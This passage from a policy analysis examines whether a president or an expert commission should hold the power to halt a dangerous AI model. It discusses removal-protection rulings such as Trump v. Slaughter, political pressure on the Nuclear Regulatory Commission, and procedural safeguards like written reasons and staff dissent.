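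Suppose the commissioner and the president each halted the same model for 90 days. The commissioner would have to show that the model met the law's definition of danger, and a company that disagreed could contest this in court. The president could cite a threat to "the economy of the United States", a standard that almost anything might meet. A citizen who disliked both orders would probably find it easier to challenge the commissioner's order, but easier to hold the president responsible at the polls.

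The commissioner's order seems more legitimate in an emergency that Congress foresaw. It would have less authority in one that Congress didn't foresee, where a regulator with a narrow law either has no power to act or is tempted to stretch the law, as the SEC did when it issued one ten-day suspension after another.

IEEPA's record is therefore better evidence against broad laws than against giving presidents emergency power. Congress could give a president a narrow power, as it did in the tariff law with the 150-day limit, or give a regulator a broad one. An AI law that defined the danger, set an expiry date and provided for quick court review would avoid many of IEEPA's problems, whoever held the power.

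An older American practice dealt with emergencies that no law covered. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Casey and colleagues write, presidents often acted without authority in a crisis, knowing that they risked impeachment and personal lawsuits. Congress then decided whether to approve their actions or cover their liability. A president could treat the Texas run this way, stopping it first and asking Congress for approval the next morning. The personal risk kept earlier presidents cautious, but the Supreme Court has since protected presidents from lawsuits for damages over their official acts and, in 2024, from most criminal prosecution for them, so a president today would risk much less.

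### What the public would accept

Polls suggest that people want someone to restrain AI but doubt that the government will do it well. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. A similar share worried more that the government would do too little than too much. In the September 2026 poll, half of adults wanted development to pause. These polls don't show whether people would rather trust a president or a commission.

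A survey experiment could measure this more directly. Every respondent would read about the same halt, including that hospitals lost a service. The four versions would differ only in whether a president or a commission ordered the halt, and whether the law behind it was broad or narrow. Reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points between any two versions would take about 1,600 people per version, or 6,400 in all. The experiment should test whether people would accept a decision they thought was wrong, since nearly everyone accepts decisions they agree with. Some versions should therefore reveal that the model was safe, and others that the president or commission refused to halt a model that later killed people.

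If the survey asked about "the president", many respondents would answer based on what they thought of Donald Trump. Describing an unnamed future president would help a little, but repeating the survey after the White House changed parties would help more. If Republicans and Democrats swapped answers, the first survey would have measured loyalty to a politician. If both still preferred the same arrangement, Congress would have good reason to think the public would tolerate a halt it disliked.

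## Political override: can a regulator's independence survive a crisis

Even if voters prefer an expert commission, Congress probably can no longer create the kind most advocates have in mind. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that a president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for any reason. The ruling almost certainly applies to any agency that can order a company to halt an AI model.

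### From Humphrey's Executor to Slaughter

The Constitution provides for appointing senior officials but, apart from impeachment, doesn't mention removing them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, even though a statute required that consent. Nine years later the Court made an exception in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired an FTC commissioner without citing any of the causes for removal listed in the FTC's statute. The Court ruled against Roosevelt because it considered the FTC's duties "predominantly quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", meaning that the commission mostly decided cases and filled in the details of laws. Congress relied on that exception when it designed dozens of later agencies.

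In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court narrowed the exception. Congress had given the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau a single director and protected that director from dismissal. The Court struck down the protection by five votes to four, but left room for protected commissions that didn't wield much executive power. For the next six years, the decision ruled out a powerful AI agency with one protected head, though a commission still looked possible.

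The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) removed most of Congress's power to protect regulators from dismissal by the president. President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 because keeping them didn't fit his administration's priorities. Six justices sided with Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone exercising part of it. Citing Hamilton, Roberts wrote that voters otherwise wouldn't know whom to blame.

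The FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, orders companies to comply or takes them to court. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) highlights the opinion's broader statement that an agency does so whenever it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties", which plainly includes issuing a halt order.

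The three dissenters answered that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887 and that the founders never agreed on the president's power to remove officials. One of them was Elena Kagan, whose 2001 article Roberts had quoted to show that agencies shielded from the president tend to fall under Congress's influence instead. Her position is consistent, since someone can want presidents to direct agencies without believing that the Constitution requires it. But the passage Roberts quoted describes a risk for an AI regulator too. A commissioner whom no president could fire would still need money from Congress, and a committee chair with a large developer in the district could apply pressure in private.

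### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, the Court protected Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to remove in August 2025 over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that five justices upheld the governors' removal protection because of the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States. Those banks influenced the currency without full presidential control, and the majority saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. A president must give a governor notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and a judge can keep the governor in office while the case continues.

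The Federal Reserve's exception is the only one so far for high-level executive officials. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, and the dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only monetary policy should be exempt from the general rule. A commission like the one Aipolis proposes would copy the Federal Reserve's structure but lack the history that justified its exception. It is hard to think of a founding-era federal body that closed dangerous businesses free of presidential control, which the commission's defenders would need as a precedent.

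Even the Federal Reserve's protection works slowly. A district judge blocked Cook's removal 15 days after Trump's notice, nearly as long as Anthropic's models were offline in June. Slaughter won in the lower courts too, but the Supreme Court kept her out of office while it considered the case. The final ruling came 15 months after her dismissal.

### What Congress could still give an AI regulator

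Congress might still be able to protect experts from removal if they issue no orders. In *Slaughter* the Court repeated an older distinction between the power to sue and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may not count as executive. A protected panel could perhaps test models and report its findings, leaving a secretary to order any halt. Nobody has tested this idea in court, and the case for protecting the panel would be weaker if it could also force a developer to hand over its weights.

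Congress could also protect an official who works under a secretary from dismissal. The Court has twice allowed Congress to limit the dismissal of certain "inferior officers", who report to someone below the president, and it didn't decide in *Slaughter* whether such limits remain valid. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint, might qualify. But the Secretary could overrule the Under Secretary, and the president could dismiss the Secretary, so the protection would mainly help the Under Secretary keep objecting.

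Federal judges have far stronger protection than either, because they serve for life. But they can act only when somebody brings a case, and if only the government can bring it, a president can prevent a halt by telling the government's lawyers not to file.

Trying to protect commissioners from removal anyway could also backfire. When the Court finds a removal provision unconstitutional, it usually strikes out that provision and leaves the rest of the law in force. If Congress gave a protected commission the power to halt any frontier model, and a court later struck down the protection, the president would control a power that Congress had deliberately kept away from presidents. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to take such power back. Congress could avoid this result by stating in the original law that the power lapses, or passes to a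 court, if the commissioners lose their protection.

### The nuclear regulator since 2025

Trump began to reduce agencies' independence well before the ruling. *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order signed on February 18, requires independent agencies to send every significant rule to the White House for review before publishing it. The White House budget director can set performance standards for their heads and, where the law allows, stop them from spending money on particular activities. No employee may take an official legal position that contradicts the president or the Attorney General. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks, the part of its work most like halting a model.

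The rule review probably wouldn't apply to a halt order against one company, but it would apply to rules defining which models are dangerous. The clause on legal interpretation could matter more in an emergency. If the Attorney General decided that a risk is "imminent" only when an attack is days away, the commission's lawyers couldn't argue otherwise in court.

The NRC has experienced most of these changes. On June 13, 2025, the White House told Commissioner Christopher Hanson in a two-line email that his position was "terminated effective immediately". According to NOTUS, no president had fired an NRC commissioner since the agency began in 1975. A White House spokesperson later said that organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" (Michigan Public, *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). ProPublica reported that Hanson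 had defended the agency's independence, and *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that he had also criticized cuts to the federal workforce.

Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, left that summer, citing family reasons. Camacho's sources, however, connect her departure to a White House meeting at which officials made clear that the Energy Secretary was in charge. That arrangement reversed Congress's decision in the 1970s to separate the regulator of nuclear power from the officials promoting it. At another meeting, Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer, told colleagues to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records that ProPublica reviewed. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that he had resisted a different suggestion from Cohen and had answered that the NRC doesn't rubber-stamp anything. Another person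 familiar with that conversation disputed Wright's account.

In January 2026 Trump made Ho Nieh chairman of the NRC. The chairman alone exercises the agency's emergency powers, so this was the appointment that mattered most for a shutdown. Acharya (2026) reports in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* that Nieh has defended the agency's autonomy while arguing that rising electricity demand requires regulators to license reactors faster.

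The administration's supporters have a reasonable case for some of the changes. Both parties had wanted quicker licensing, and President Biden signed a law for that purpose in 2024. Rules written for large reactors can make little sense for small ones. Two Energy Department officials told Camacho that Adam Blake, the department's liaison to the NRC, had not told commissioners how to vote on any specific item. The White House is not known to have stopped the NRC from closing a dangerous plant.

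The reasons to worry that politics could prevent a future shutdown are less direct. In September 2025 the two remaining Democratic commissioners told a Senate committee that Trump might fire them at any time if they crossed him, including over safety rules. One NRC official told ProPublica that colleagues "think twice" before raising something the industry or the White House would dislike. At Davis-Besse, the staff at least drafted a shutdown order and sent it to the commissioners. If employees are too frightened to draft one, a shutdown could be prevented without the president intervening.

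### Pressure without dismissal

A president can also weaken a regulator by letting its staff leave. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). An AI regulator would be more vulnerable because it might have only a few dozen people who can interpret a strange test result, and moving five of them to other work could delay a finding by weeks.

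Those losses would harm detection most, and detection took up most of the time in the old nuclear cases. One draft proposal at the NRC would cut inspection time for emergency preparedness by 56%, according to a CNN report that ProPublica cites. Protecting commissioners from being fired wouldn't help them halt a dangerous model if nobody had been sent to look for the danger.

Control of the budget works in a similar way. If a commission wanted to spend $2 million rerunning tests on a suspect model, the budget director could try to block only that expense, so the public would see no cut to the agency's budget.

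The president also controls the intelligence agencies. In the earlier example, a report about foreign hackers was the reason to halt a model that would otherwise have been worth leaving on. If the agencies withheld that report, even an honest commission would leave the model on. A law could require them to share relevant intelligence with the regulator and to record any refusal, although the regulator would still have to know enough to ask for it.

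Public pressure is even easier for a president to use. A president could publicly identify the commissioner who switched off a hospital's software and invite angry patients to complain. NOTUS notes that an NRC chairman resigned in 2012 after political pressure, though no president fired him. Removal protection doesn't help much here, because an official under pressure may choose to resign.

A president's most powerful way to override a regulator may be to refuse to enforce its orders. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Three days later Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he repeatedly extended the delay while Americans kept using the app. In *Slaughter* the Court described decisions about how hard to pursue lawbreakers as part of the president's power. If a president declined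 to enforce an order halting an AI model, a developer that restored the model could owe $10 million a day and pay nothing. A careful company might still obey, since the next president could try to collect.

### Resisting each kind of override

A design that stops a president from forcing a halt may still let the president block one. The table shows what a president would need to override the experts under four arrangements.

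| Who holds the power | To block a halt | To force a halt | To lift a halt early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet secretary | An instruction | An instruction | An instruction |
| Commission without removal protection | Enough dismissals to prevent a vote | New members, or another law | New members, or dismissals alone under some voting rules |
| Secretary who needs a judge's approval | An instruction | The judge's agreement | The judge's agreement, if the halt is a court order |
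| State government with its own law | A court ruling or an act of Congress against the state | Another law, since the state may refuse | A court ruling or an act of Congress against the state |

Blocking a halt is the hardest form of override to prevent because it can require no action. The best defense is to let somebody outside the president's control start a halt. A state could do so if Congress did not preempt state action, although state officials would probably have less classified information and might have local reasons to protect or punish a company. Congress could also let an outside evaluator sue when a secretary ignored a referral, much as workers can under the workplace-safety law. A judge might then order the secretary to decide by a deadline, but probably would not dictate the decision.

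Quick court review protects against a forced halt better than a commission does, because a president who failed to persuade the commissioners could use export law instead, as the Commerce Department did in June. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would block some of these ways around the commission.

A commission's voting rule could make a halt difficult to lift early. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require supermajority votes, so the president's party would usually need a vote from the other party. But a president can now fire the other party's members. Suppose a five-member commission has halted a model, and the law requires four votes to lift the halt. If the president fires two members who support the halt, the remaining three are one vote short, and the president needs the Senate to confirm a replacement. If the law instead requires four votes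 to continue the halt, firing the same two members ends it.

This protection would also make a halt based on a false alarm just as hard to end. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act. It would make sense to require a simple majority to start a short halt, a supermajority to lift it before the experts are satisfied, and a judge's review soon afterwards.

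### A president's changing views

Trump's statements in the fall of 2026 suggest how much an elected leader's position can shift during a single halt. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". On October 4 he announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

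These statements span 66 days, less than half of the 135 days a model could be off under the FRONTIER Act before a second full finding. A secretary who ordered a halt in October and wanted to keep the president's confidence might have had trouble knowing whether to renew the halt. Hospitals deciding whether to pay for a backup model would have faced the same uncertainty, and in September they could reasonably have concluded that a halt was unlikely.

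But changing one's mind isn't a fault in itself, and a leader who ignored new facts would be more dangerous than an inconsistent one. Supporters of elected leaders can say that a president who softened his position while half of adults wanted a pause and his party was losing Congress was doing what democracy requires. An official insulated from that pressure might have held to the wrong position, much as the FAA's acting head did after the 737 MAX's second crash. Two days after the crash, he defended keeping the plane in service, and Trump announced its grounding the next day.

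The statements may also be less contradictory than they sound, because someone can accept a few specific limits on AI and still oppose a broad law. And Trump's words have been a poor guide to his administration's actions. It forced two models offline three months before he called the danger a hoax.

I think the more useful question is what moved him.

If the president changed his position because of new test results, that would be evidence of good judgment about halts. A change in response to polls would be relevant only to the value judgments in the decision, such as how much disruption to accept. The public record doesn't show which of these was the reason. It also covers only one president, who changes his statements unusually often.

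### Safeguards that don't depend on job security

Congress can still require officials to explain themselves. The Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. A duty to give reasons is therefore probably safer in court than a rule letting an expert veto the president's decision.

An AI law could require anyone who found an imminent danger to refer it to the official with the power to halt training or deployment, who would have to decide within, say, 24 hours. The government's technical staff would write down their own conclusion before that decision. An official who overruled them would sign a statement of reasons, and Congress would receive both documents within a day. The public would get the staff's findings once publishing them no longer helped attackers.

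These duties could change a leader's incentives. In the earlier example, a leader who counted only a tenth of the loss waited until the probability of disaster passed 2% instead of 0.2%. If knowing that a signed refusal would be released after a disaster made the leader count half the loss, the threshold would fall to 0.4%. But if fear of blame made the leader count double the loss, the threshold would fall to 0.1%, and some halts would do more harm than good. Experts who expect publication might also exaggerate dangers to protect themselves. The law should therefore require signed reasons for halting against the staff's advice as well as for refusing to halt.

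Written dissent works only if employees are willing to file it. The NRC lets employees file formal "non-concurrences", and in a letter the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the agency for those filed during its current overhaul of 47 regulations. Employees who fear dismissal may not file any. The Congressional Research Service thinks the reasoning in *Slaughter* may also raise doubts about job protection for ordinary civil servants, which could make them more reluctant to dissent.

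Notice to Congress can also come too late or reach people who don't want to act. By the time the senators sent their letter in September 2026, about 16 months after Trump ordered the overhaul, the NRC had finished reorganizing. If a president's allies control both houses, they may ignore a warning. Sending every notice to the senior members of both parties would at least reach someone with a reason to ask questions.

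### How to tell whether the safeguards work

American aviation already has a version of this arrangement. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes recommendations, but it can't ground a plane. The Transportation Department must answer each recommendation within 90 days and explain any refusal. Researchers could check how often the department refused, whether its reasons were sound, and how often a refusal was followed by the kind of accident the board had warned about. They would also need to count the recommendations that would have brought no benefit, since a department that accepted every recommendation would look safe but might impose large, needless costs.

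Researchers could run a harsher test at the NRC by comparing the years before and after 2025. They would look at how many non-concurrences (written dissents) employees filed, how serious they were, and how long the agency took to act on dangerous inspection findings. A fall in dissents could mean that managers were making better decisions or that employees were afraid, so researchers would also need confidential interviews or surveys. If dissents fell while employees privately reported as many concerns as before, the written-dissent safeguard would be failing.

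For AI, the best evidence of whether the safeguards work would come from disagreements between officials and their staff. Each side could record its estimate of the danger before the official decided, and an outside panel could later judge both estimates without knowing whose they were. If the safeguards work, officials should overrule good advice less often after the law takes effect, while still correcting staff who are wrong. Halts may be too rare to show this for many years, so the panel should also review decisions to delay releases or restrict particular users, which are more common and come under similar political pressure.
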